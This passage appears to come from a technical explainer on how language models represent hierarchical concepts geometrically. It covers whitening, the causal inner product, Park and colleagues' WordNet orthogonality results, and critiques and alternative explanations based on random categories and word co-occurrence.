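where A^(−T) is the inverse transpose of A. The new dot product ℓ(x)·g(y) equals λ(x)·γ(y) − λ(x)·c. The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and all probabilities stay as they were. This is the difficulty that Yao and colleagues raised about comparing vectors by angle. Something other than the model's predictions has to decide which coordinates to use.

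In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) require the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles, to put causally separable concepts at right angles. They call an inner product that does this a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't make both switches at once.

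### Why whitening gives the right angles

To find such an inner product, Park's team assume that separable concepts are almost independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that the word is French doesn't help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Values along the two concept directions should then be uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

Whitening the unembedding vectors turns this into a statement about angles:

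g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally. After whitening, the covariance matrix is the identity, so the covariance between the readings along two directions u and v is u·v. Two readings are therefore uncorrelated exactly when their directions are at right angles. Whitening is a special case of the transformation above, with A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and c = E[γ], so the model's predictions don't change as long as we transform the activations to match.

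Other choices would also satisfy the principle. Requiring d separable concepts to be at right angles in a d-dimensional space leaves d numbers free, in effect one scale for each concept. Park and colleagues say they have no principled way to set these numbers and use the simplest option.

Whitening also lets the same vector be used to measure a concept in an activation and to change it. In the original coordinates, these take two different vectors. For gender, the difference between the unembedding vectors of "queen" and "king" is used to measure the concept, and Cov(γ)^(−1) times that difference is added to the activation to change it.

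The 2023 experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and 27 contrasts, such as male and female, singular and plural, or English and French. For every contrast except thing and part, the word pairs shared a direction. Most of these directions were nearly orthogonal to one another after whitening, and the exceptions were mainly for related contrasts, such as different verb forms. Adding the gender vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In similar prompts, adding it favoured "queen" over "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king".

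### Why every animal word must get the same score

Words for male and female come in natural pairs, but "is an animal" has no opposite to form pairs with. Park's team therefore define a category in their 2025 paper by the set of words that belong to it. Mammal is subordinate to animal because every mammal word is also an animal word.

The paper then sets two conditions that a perfect animal vector must meet in every context. Adding the vector to the activation must make an animal word more likely, and it must not affect any concept that is separable from animal or subordinate to it. For instance, it may not favour mammals over birds, or dogs over cats.

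These conditions determine the scores of all words. If a is the animal vector, adding it changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by

a·g(dog) − a·g(cat)

The second condition requires this to be zero, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with a. The argument works for any two animal words, so all animal words get the same score. It also works for any two words that aren't animals, such as "table" and "piano", so these all share a score. The first condition makes the animal score higher, and we can choose the origin so that the lower score is zero. This is Theorem 4 of the paper.

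So far, a is only a direction, because a vector twice as long would satisfy the same conditions. The theorem supplies a natural length. Let u be the direction scaled to length one, let b be the score of animal words along u, and set a = b·u. Then a·g(y) = b² = ‖a‖² for every animal word, so

a·g(y) / ‖a‖² = 1 for animal words and 0 for all others

Once vectors have lengths, we can add and subtract them. Bird minus mammal, for example, represents the contrast between the two classes.

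A perfect animal vector would give every animal the same score, so it couldn't represent some animals as more typical than others. Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce such a vector. They expect the scores to cluster around two values, one for animals and one for everything else, with a spread that is small compared with the gap between them.

### Why mammal is animal plus something at right angles

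Let a be the animal vector and m the mammal vector. By Theorem 4, the difference m − a has a dot product of ‖m‖² − ‖a‖² with mammal words, −‖a‖² with other animal words and 0 with all other words. Adding m − a to an activation therefore makes mammal words more likely relative to other animal words.

Adding the animal vector, a, must not change the odds of mammals against other animals, so a must be orthogonal to the vector used to measure that contrast. Under a causal inner product, the vectors used to measure and change a contrast point in the same direction. This gives the first part of Theorem 8, that a is also orthogonal to m − a, where m is the mammal vector.

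The last step is needed because the scores alone don't guarantee a right angle. Suppose, in two dimensions, that all mammal words are at (1, 2), all other animal words at (1, −1) and all remaining words at (0, 0). The vectors a = (1, 0) and m = (1.5, 1.5) give the scores that Theorem 4 requires, but m − a = (0.5, 1.5), which is 72 degrees from a. The writing vector (0.5, 1.5) isn't parallel to (0, 3), the difference between the two groups of words, so these are not causal coordinates. If we move the mammals to (1, 1), then m = (1, 1), m − a = (0, 1) and the angle is 90 degrees. A test for right angles therefore tests both whether the categories have such vectors and whether whitening has found the right coordinates.

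Three more results follow:

- The animal vector is orthogonal to bird minus mammal. Both bird − animal and mammal − animal are orthogonal to animal, so the difference between them is too.
- Animal minus plant is also orthogonal to bird minus mammal.
- The steps down a branch are orthogonal to each other. Mammal − animal is at right angles to dog − mammal.

The vectors for animal, mammal and dog might be (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1), with each level adding a component in a new dimension. Categories at the same level should also have similar vectors because they share a component. If bird adds one unit to animal in a fourth dimension, mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

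### Triangles and tetrahedra

Some concepts have more than two values. An animal's class, for example, can be mammal, bird, fish or reptile. Park's team represent such a concept as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or cube, in any number of dimensions. The polytope's corners are the vectors of the concept's values.

The vectors for a natural set of categories should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. This follows from the assumption that the model can make one category more likely without changing the odds among the others. If fish, bird and mammal lay on a line in that order, a push along the line that favoured mammal over bird would also favour bird over fish. In a triangle, a push towards the mammal corner at right angles to the opposite side leaves the odds of fish against bird unchanged. By Theorem 8, the animal vector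 is orthogonal to the whole triangle. The full hierarchy is then a set of simplices, one for each branching, in mutually orthogonal subspaces.

Any list of vectors has a polytope, even the list dog, sandwich and running, as Park and colleagues point out, so the polytope's existence is not a finding. Almost any four vectors in 2,048 dimensions also form a tetrahedron. The testable predictions are that each category's words gather near its corner and that the shape is orthogonal to the parent category. Plots of Gemma's animal words agree with both predictions, although the word lists for these plots came from ChatGPT-4 and the researchers checked them by hand. WordNet, by contrast, divides animals into less familiar groups, such as chordates and aquatic vertebrates.

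### The WordNet experiment

For the main test, Park's team collected all the words below each WordNet category in the hierarchy. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the categories with at least 50 words that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

Theorem 4 indicates how to estimate the vectors. The words in a category should score well above the rest of the vocabulary and as equally as possible among themselves, which is close to what LDA aims for. If μ is the average whitened vector of the category's words and Σ is their covariance matrix, the estimate is

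v = (u·μ)u, where u is Σ⁻¹μ scaled to length one

The formula doesn't need an average for the other words because whitening already moves the average of the whole vocabulary to zero. There are far fewer words than dimensions, so the researchers shrank Σ towards a multiple of the identity. The plain average μ also worked as a category vector, but the scores along it varied more.

For each category, they estimated v from 70% of the words and computed g(y)·v/‖v‖² for the other 30% and for random words. In Gemma-2B, the held-out members of most categories scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. The verb categories gave similar results, as did the noun categories in LLaMA-3-8B.

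The held-out words' scores are the important result because nothing in the formula makes them close to 1. The training words average exactly 1 because of how the formula sets the length of v, and random words average about 0 along any vector because the vocabulary is centred. When Park's team shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out scores fell to about 0. The test may still be somewhat easy, because the lists contain several forms of each word and the paper doesn't mention keeping them together in the split. For example, "dogs" could be a test word for a vector trained on "dog".

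Next, the researchers measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. It was close to 0 for most noun categories in Gemma-2B, and LLaMA-3-8B again gave similar results. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal, but that doesn't explain this result, because the parent vector appears on both sides of the comparison. If parent and child were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine would be −0.71. With randomly chosen parents, it was far from 0.

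The right angles depend on whitening. When Park's team centred Gemma's unembedding vectors without whitening them, the cosines were not close to 0. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some independent support for whitening, since an SAE trained on an unwhitened unembedding matrix learned no meaningful features.

Researchers dispute whether the right angles reflect meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that they appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) reproduce them from statistics on which words occur together.

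### From plant to animal

Park's team also tested whether a category vector changes only what it should. They scaled the vector from plant to animal to a standard length and added it to the activation. They then computed how much this changed the logit differences between plant and animal words and between mammal and reptile words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all word pairs for three such tests in Gemma-2B.

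| Vector added | Change in this contrast | Contrast one or more levels down | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is almost zero, as the theory requires, but individual pairs do change, with a standard deviation of 1.22. For a typical mammal-reptile pair, the odds shift by a factor of about three in either direction.

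These figures were calculated without running the model. Adding a vector v changes the logit difference between two words from ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) to (ℓ + v)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), a change of v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) in every context. Each figure in the table is therefore the dot product of a category vector and a difference between word vectors, so the table repeats the projection results in different units.

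This test is also weaker than the projections because the vectors were computed from the full word lists, which include the words in the table. Fitting the animal vector to all animal words tends to give mammals and reptiles similar scores, so a small change in that contrast was already likely.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a later paper by Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), distinguishes logit differences from probabilities. Adding a vector can leave the odds of "king" against "King" unchanged while both lose most of their probability to an unrelated word. The paper shows a similar problem in Gemma-3-4B with a text that ends in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". The likely next words are verbs such as "maintain" or "operate". Adding a vector for third-person verb forms produces "maintains" and "operates" when the vector is strong enough, but at intermediate strengths much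 of the probability goes to words like "to".

Their alternative, dual steering, starts from a probe β and changes the activation in small steps. Each step Δλ solves

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ

where ε sets the size of the step. The covariance here weights each word by its current probability, whereas whitening weights the whole vocabulary equally. When the model is choosing between "maintain" and "operate", the variation among animal names hardly counts. Dual steering disturbed unrelated words less than simple addition did for the concepts they tested. If they are right, the appropriate way to measure angles changes with the context, so a single whitening can only be an approximation even in the last layer.

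### Categories as lists of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* defines a category by its attributes, whereas Park's team define it by its members. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and everything in the half-space beyond the threshold has the attribute. A category is the overlap of the half-spaces of all its attributes. A narrower category has more attributes, so its region lies inside that of the broader one. For example, a bird has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle also hunts, so the eagle region lies inside the bird region.

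In the study, Bo Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet. GPT-4o proposed attributes for each part and labelled which concepts have them. Xiong represented each concept by its last-layer activations, averaged over the tokens of its name and over its synonyms. Unlike unembedding vectors, these averages can represent names of several tokens, such as "German shepherd". Xiong then used regularised LDA to find a direction for each attribute, and set the threshold halfway between the average for concepts with the attribute and the average for those without it.

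To decide whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong first computes a profile for each, which lists its readings along all attribute directions and has length one. If π_A(m) is A's reading for attribute m, the score is

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

Here σ is the sigmoid and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is large for attributes that B clearly has and small for those it lacks. The score is an average of how strongly A has each attribute, weighted by how strongly B has it. In an invented example with two attributes, feathers and hunting, bird has the profile (0.9, −0.44) and eagle has (0.7, 0.7). The formula correctly scores "eagle is a bird" higher (0.67) than "bird is an eagle" (0.55). Cosine similarity couldn't distinguish the two statements, because it is the same in both directions.

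The table shows F1 scores in percent for recovering the attributes of concepts and for recovering which concepts fall under which.

| Domain | Attributes, Llama-3.1-8B | Attributes, Gemma-7B | Inclusion, Llama-3.1-8B | Inclusion, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 83.2 | 77.1 | 75.1 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 83.2 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| Food | 80.1 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| Events | 71.5 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
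| Cognition | 75.0 | 75.4 | 69.6 | 66.4 |

Random directions score 45–50% for attributes and 33–51% for inclusion. A baseline that uses simple averages instead of LDA scores 50–68% for attributes and 51–67% for inclusion. The activations therefore contain much information about which category includes which, but far from enough to rebuild WordNet without errors. Results are better for physical things than for abstract domains such as events and cognition, where moving from the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model to the 70-billion-parameter one helps most.

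The evidence for a full lattice is weaker. In a lattice, any two concepts have a join, the narrowest category that contains both, and a meet, the broadest category that both contain. Xiong's joins look reasonable. For dog and wolf, the top results include "predator", "animal" and "canine". But for the meet of horse and zebra, the method returns "horse", "pony" and "stallion". No animal is both a horse and a zebra, so these words are closer to a list of things like a horse than to an intersection.

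### Activations and the unembedding covariance

Park and colleagues state that their technique works only for the final layer, and that how to measure angles in the internal layers is an open question. Whitening relies on the direct link between activations and unembedding vectors, which exists only in the final layer. Their method also needs concepts that a single token can name. This is one reason why Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) use other methods to look for hierarchies in the middle layers of Llama in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*.

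The right angles found between word vectors may not hold for activations. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies the same kind of estimator to activations that two Qwen-based models compute for texts about mathematical concepts. The cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector was about −0.67, whereas a right angle would give 0. For unrelated parents it was −0.70, so in these models a concept was hardly more closely related to its parent than to a random concept.

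Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, compared concept vectors from activations directly with the covariance of the unembedding vectors. They used the 27 contrasts of the 2023 paper and 17 models, including two Gemma 2 and two Llama 3.2 models. For each contrast, they computed the average difference between the final-layer activations of the paired words. They then split this vector into components along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered from the direction in which the unembedding vectors vary most to the one in which they vary least. (They didn't subtract the average first, but doing so made little difference.)

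They went down this order until they had covered half of the concept vector's squared length, then recorded the share of the total variance covered by that point. A share near 1 means that much of the concept vector lies in directions along which the unembedding vectors hardly vary.

| Model | Concept vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.964 | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.927 | 0.849 |
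| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Average of all 17 models | 0.926 | 0.758 |

In Gemma-2-2B, half of a typical concept vector lies in directions that hold less than 4% of the variance. In the two Llama models, concept vectors are no different from random ones. A second measure, based on the whole curve instead of its halfway point, shows concept vectors leaning towards the low-variance directions in all 17 models. But it shows random vectors leaning that way too, and concept vectors lean more strongly than random ones in only 13 models, which don't include the two Llama models.

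By contrast, the difference between the unembedding vectors of paired words such as "king" and "queen" lies more in the high-variance directions than the difference between the vectors of two random words does. This holds in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and two other models. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model moves meaning from high-variance to low-variance directions as it processes a text.

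The causal inner product offers a simpler explanation for part of this, though it doesn't fit all the results. In the original coordinates, the vector that writes a concept is Cov(γ)^(−1) times the one that reads it. Suppose the unembedding vectors have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, and the difference between two words' vectors is (2, 0.5). The writing vector is then (2/4, 0.5/0.25) = (0.5, 2), so the larger component has become the smaller one. If word differences lean towards high-variance directions, activation differences should therefore lean towards low-variance ones. However, the formula predicts a clear effect in the Llama models, where there is none beyond chance, and it applies only to the last layer, whereas the lean is already noticeable after the first.

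Acharya's team tested whether whitening helps to carry concept directions from one language to another. They rotated one language's directions to match another's, with and without whitening. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening had a win rate of 50.3% over rotation alone. When they kept the variances but replaced the eigenvectors with random ones, the win rate was 51.0%. At least for this task, the particular directions that the causal inner product picks out made no difference.

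Acharya's team also split each concept vector into the part along the 10% of eigenvectors with the highest variance and the part along the 10% with the lowest. They added each part separately to activations in the middle and later layers and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% in Gemma-2-2B and 383% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.8% and 223% for the low-variance part. For each model, these figures come from the steering strength at which the difference was most consistent across concepts, among the strengths that kept both increases below 1,000%. The low-variance part may therefore damage fluency less, but the team did not test whether it still changes the concept.

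## Would meaningless categories show the same arrangement, and where does it come from?

Meaningless categories show much of the same arrangement: lists of random words also produce right angles and tetrahedra, mainly because the list for a broad category contains every word in the list for a narrower one. Two findings depend on meaning. Words left out of the computation still score as members of their category, and neighbouring categories such as mammal and bird have similar vectors. Both could come from how often words occur together in text.

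### Toasters and penguins

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reruns the code of Park and colleagues, with the same settings, on three inputs that shouldn't produce a meaningful hierarchy:

- Five nonsense categories, each with around 100 unrelated words. One list starts with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".
- Six groups of emotion words, including joy and sadness.
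- The original animal lists, but with random vectors in place of Gemma-2B's trained unembedding vectors.

The nonsense categories gave the same right angles and simplices as the animals, and so did the random vectors. The words for joy scored around 0 on the sadness vector, although one might expect opposites to have negative scores. A shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, had already reported the results for emotions and nonsense.

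The emotion result is consistent with the theory. Under Theorem 4, every word outside a category scores 0 on that category, so "bliss" and "table" should both score 0 on sadness. Steering in both directions also remains possible if opposites are orthogonal, although the posts conclude otherwise. To steer from sadness to joy, one would add the joy vector minus the sadness vector, which favours joy words over sadness words.

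The nonsense categories are harder to dismiss, because a plot that looks the same for animals and toasters can't be evidence about animals. A commenter on the post explains that the plots look alike because the animal list includes the mammal words, so these words are bound to score high on both vectors. The code also seems to remove the animal component from the mammal vector before using it as the vertical axis, which would put the two axes at right angles for any data.

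### Random vectors and whitening

The post gives two reasons to expect right angles everywhere. One is that random vectors with many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 entries, so the standard deviation is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

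The other reason is whitening. Trained word vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so many pairs have large positive or negative cosines. Whitening makes the variation equal in all directions. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, the squared cosine between two words averages about 1/2,048, the same as for random vectors.

With no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can even make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal. The post illustrates this with six tokens, the letters a to f, in six dimensions. It calls a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and then divides the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). After whitening, each token has its own axis. The vectors that satisfy Theorem 4 are

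blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Their difference, lant − blegg, is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so lant is blegg plus a vector orthogonal to it, just as mammal is supposed to be with animal. The nant − lant difference is also orthogonal to blegg. These categories mean nothing, and any other nested grouping of the letters would show the same orthogonality.

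Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so whitening can't make all of its word vectors orthogonal. The post argues that they will still be nearly orthogonal, and that made-up hierarchies will therefore approximately satisfy the theorem.

### What the controls rule out

Park and colleagues anticipated some of this and ran three controls. The first used randomly chosen parents and gave cosines far from 0. They took this as a sign that the right angles don't arise merely because the space has many dimensions.

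This is less informative than it looks. Let p and c be a parent and a child vector of equal length, with cosine ρ between them. Then

cos(c − p, p) = (ρ − 1) / √(2(1 − ρ)) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

For unrelated vectors of equal length, ρ is about 0 and the result is about −0.71, because p is subtracted in the difference. The result is −0.45 if the child vector is twice as long as the parent vector, and −0.89 if it is half as long. A value far from 0 is therefore not evidence of structure, since unrelated vectors also produce one.

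The control rules out high dimensions as the only explanation. But unlike the true parent, a random parent has an unrelated meaning and a list that usually doesn't contain the child's words, and the control doesn't show which of these differences matters.

Park's team reassigned the unembedding vectors to words at random, which removed the meaning but kept the lists nested. The cosines stayed close to 0, so nested lists are enough to produce the right angles. The paper's appendix explains why, using a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" and a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". As in the blegg example, if the six word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the child's average minus the parent's average is orthogonal to the parent's average.

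For the third control, Park's team computed each category vector from a separately drawn sample of 70% of that category's words, so the mammal sample included words that were missing from the animal sample. With shuffled vectors, the cosines fell to about −0.2, but with Gemma's real vectors they stayed near 0. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

The table shows what the four kinds of right angle in Theorem 8 would look like if the categories were meaningless. The theory predicts 0 in every row. The figures assume that each category vector is a plain average, that unrelated vectors are equally long, and that each list in the last column is twice as long as the next narrower one.

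| Vectors compared | Unrelated vectors | Nested lists of random words | Nested lists, 70% samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal − animal with animal | −0.71 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Dog − mammal with mammal − animal | −0.50 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Bird − mammal with animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird − mammal with animal − plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are always 0, so a right angle there is not evidence about meaning. Only the first two rows can distinguish real categories from random ones, and only when the samples are drawn separately. Park's team tested these two across the whole WordNet hierarchy. The test is weaker when the parent is much larger than the child. With a parent list ten times as long, random words would give −0.10 in the first row.

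### What the split test measures

The split test is closely related to the scores of held-out words. The mammal-minus-animal vector is orthogonal to the animal vector exactly when the mammal vector has a score of 1 on the animal vector. About 70% of the words in the mammal sample are also in the animal sample, where the average score is 1 by construction. The other 30% are held-out words for the animal vector. If their average score is s, and mammals are neither more nor less typical than other animals, the mammal average scores

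0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × s

With shuffled vectors, s is about 0 and the score is 0.7, so the right angle disappears. With Gemma's real vectors, s is close to 1, so the score is too. The right angle is a real result about meaning, but it is largely the same result as the finding that held-out words score about 1, because it follows almost automatically from it.

The similarity between sibling categories is better independent evidence. Mammal and bird share few or no words, so overlapping lists can't explain why their vectors are similar. In Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues found that categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors. After shuffling, parent and child vectors were still similar because the categories shared words, but sibling vectors were nearly orthogonal.

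The simplices have no comparable support, because almost any small set of vectors forms a simplex in 2,048 dimensions. Only with an enormous number of categories would one be likely to fall inside the shape formed by the others.

### Concepts without nested lists

The vectors for mathematical concepts provide a test without nested lists. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* uses a separate set of texts for each concept, so the averages for "monoid" and "group" come from different texts, even though every group is a monoid.

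In two Qwen-based models, the right-angle test with the estimator from Park's team gave −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. By the formula above, these values correspond to a cosine between parent and child of about 0.1 for true parents and 0.02 for random ones.

Simpler vectors, which subtract the average over all concepts but skip the whitening, do capture how close two structures are. On a parent's vector, a structure's texts scored 72–85% as high as the parent's own texts. But these vectors don't capture which structure includes the other. Ancestors scored higher than unrelated structures at the same distance in only 49–55% of comparisons. This held in four models, including one based on Llama 8B, and simple word counts from the texts gave the same pattern.

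The Qwen-based models contain information about which objects belong to which structures. A linear probe trained on statements about other structures could tell true statements from near misses, such as the false claim that S₃, a non-commutative group, is abelian. Its AUROC was about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. The concept vectors therefore fail even though the models represent the relation.

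These results concern activations for whole texts, mostly about concepts with multi-token names, so they don't contradict the WordNet results for word vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the right angle at every layer for WordNet concepts and an average cosine of 0.72 between parent and child. These results alone don't show that the arrangement depends on meaning, because nested lists of random words would also give a right angle, and a cosine of 0.71 if the child's list were half as long as the parent's.

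### A hierarchy from word counts

If the similarity of mammal and bird reflects meaning, the next question is where it comes from. Nava and Wyart trace it to word co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. They measure this with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as that.

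In English Wikipedia, with a window of 16 words, the average M fell roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet. The fitted curve, 1.967·exp(−1.235d) for words d steps apart, gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings such as "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors from neighbouring words, approximately turns this matrix into coordinates. The main directions of variation among the vectors are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. For just the four words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", the fitted curve gives:

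| Pattern over bird, fish, flower, tree | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.16 | Nothing; it is common to all four |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.11 | Animals from plants |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.80 | Bird from fish |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.80 | Flower from tree |

The broad division comes before the finer ones, even though the method is given no information about categories. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any complete binary tree, including its inner nodes, as long as co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

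To test the theory, they sampled 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted main directions with those of word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did. The match in Gemma also held without whitening, whereas the right angles that Park's team found did not. The match was much weaker, but still above chance, in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

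Nava and Wyart then built artificial vectors from the WordNet tree and the fitted curve, a formula with two fitted numbers, and repeated the 70% test. True parents gave cosines close to 0, though not exactly 0 even without noise. Random parents and shuffled vectors did not give cosines close to 0. The right angles therefore don't require a language model to have developed a mechanism for handling categories.

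The arrangement may depend little on how often any two particular words appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that related geometric patterns persist after large changes to the co-occurrence statistics of the words involved, because many other words help produce them. "Owl" could therefore end up near "penguin" even if the two rarely appeared together, as long as both often appeared near words such as "wings" and "nest".

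Co-occurrence explains the pattern well, but that doesn't prove Gemma learned it this way. The theory applies to word2vec, and Nava and Wyart leave open whether it extends to training transformers. They also excluded ambiguous words, whose meaning a language model has to infer from context. Even if the hierarchy does come from co-occurrence, it still reflects meaning, because words for birds occur together when people write about birds.

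### Why training might produce directions

Co-occurrence explains which words end up close together. A separate question is why a concept such as gender should have the same direction for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives this from next-token prediction. In its model of language, each word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and the context determines some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

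Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, a male word is twice as likely as its female counterpart. A model that has learned these odds must satisfy

h · (u_king − u_queen) = h · (u_man − u_woman) = log 2

for each such context's final activation h. The two differences then have the same dot product with all these activations, so they can't differ in any direction that the activations span.

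This argument requires the odds to be the same in all these contexts, which is unrealistic. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second argument for contexts that make the gender clear. The wrong word should then have probability 0, which a softmax can only approach as the logit difference grows without limit. With the activations fixed, gradient descent makes each word pair's difference vector grow longer and align with the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. That direction is the same for all word pairs, so the difference vectors become parallel.

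In simulations with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or higher. Given enough dimensions, the vectors for different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when the concepts were statistically dependent. Orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent. In LLaMA-2-7B, the predicted alignment between activations and word vectors was present but much weaker than in the simulations.

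Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that each word determines all its concepts. They show that, if text reveals its underlying concepts almost completely and some further conditions hold, the final activation is approximately

h ≈ A·log p(concepts | context) + b

where A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector, and the logarithm applies to the probability of each possible combination of concepts. This would explain why linear probes work, since a logistic probe also assumes that the log odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation.

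Both theories cover the final layer, and neither guarantees that a semantic arrangement lasts. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained models on synthetic languages in which each context had a single correct next token. Early in training, contexts with related meanings grouped together, but the grouping later disappeared and only the identity of the next token mattered. In this end state, all the tokens are equally far apart, much like the letters in the blegg example, and any nested categories would give right angles. Real language models evidently keep semantic structure, which raises the question of what stops them from reaching this state.

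Training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues describe evidence that relations between a subject and an object tend to become linear when the corresponding facts appear often in the training data, but not when they are rare.

### Does the architecture require directions?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute the arrangement to the transformer itself. Attention copies information between tokens through a matrix, and the unembedding is also a matrix. If such a component reads a feature as w·h, anything orthogonal to w has no effect on the result, so the relevant information must lie along the same direction in every context.

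This is correct, but the theorem assumes that the feature can be read linearly, which is what most needs explaining. It also explains little about the MLPs, which can combine several readings non-linearly.

In an experiment that supports this argument, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. So a network without a linear output layer can solve the task without making the answer linearly readable, although the answer is sometimes linearly readable anyway.

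They also compared each LLaMA-3-8B attention head's output for a category's name, such as "France", with its outputs for descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The name's output was more similar to those for descriptions of its own category than to those for descriptions of other categories in 91.5% of heads for countries, 97.6% for animals and 89.6% for emotions. This suggests that names and descriptions share directions within the model. The architecture may be the reason, but training on text in which names and descriptions appear in similar contexts could have the same effect.

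### Which parts of the claim survive?

There is good evidence that, in the output layers of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, the words of a category share a component that is also found in the category's words outside the sample, and that neighbouring categories have similar vectors. The right angle between a parent's vector and the difference between parent and child also holds in the split test, but only after whitening, and it adds little to the held-out scores. Random vectors also produce the simplices and the right angles between sibling contrasts and their parent, so these are not evidence of meaning.

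A stricter test of the right angles would compute the animal vector without any mammal words, then check whether mammals still score 1 on it. Random vectors would score about 0. A score of 1 for mammals would mean that the vector describes animals in general, including those not used to compute it.

Even that would not show whether the model uses the animal vector when it predicts a word, since word2vec-style vectors have much the same hierarchy but no layers that could use it.

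## Why can a probe succeed on information the model does not use?

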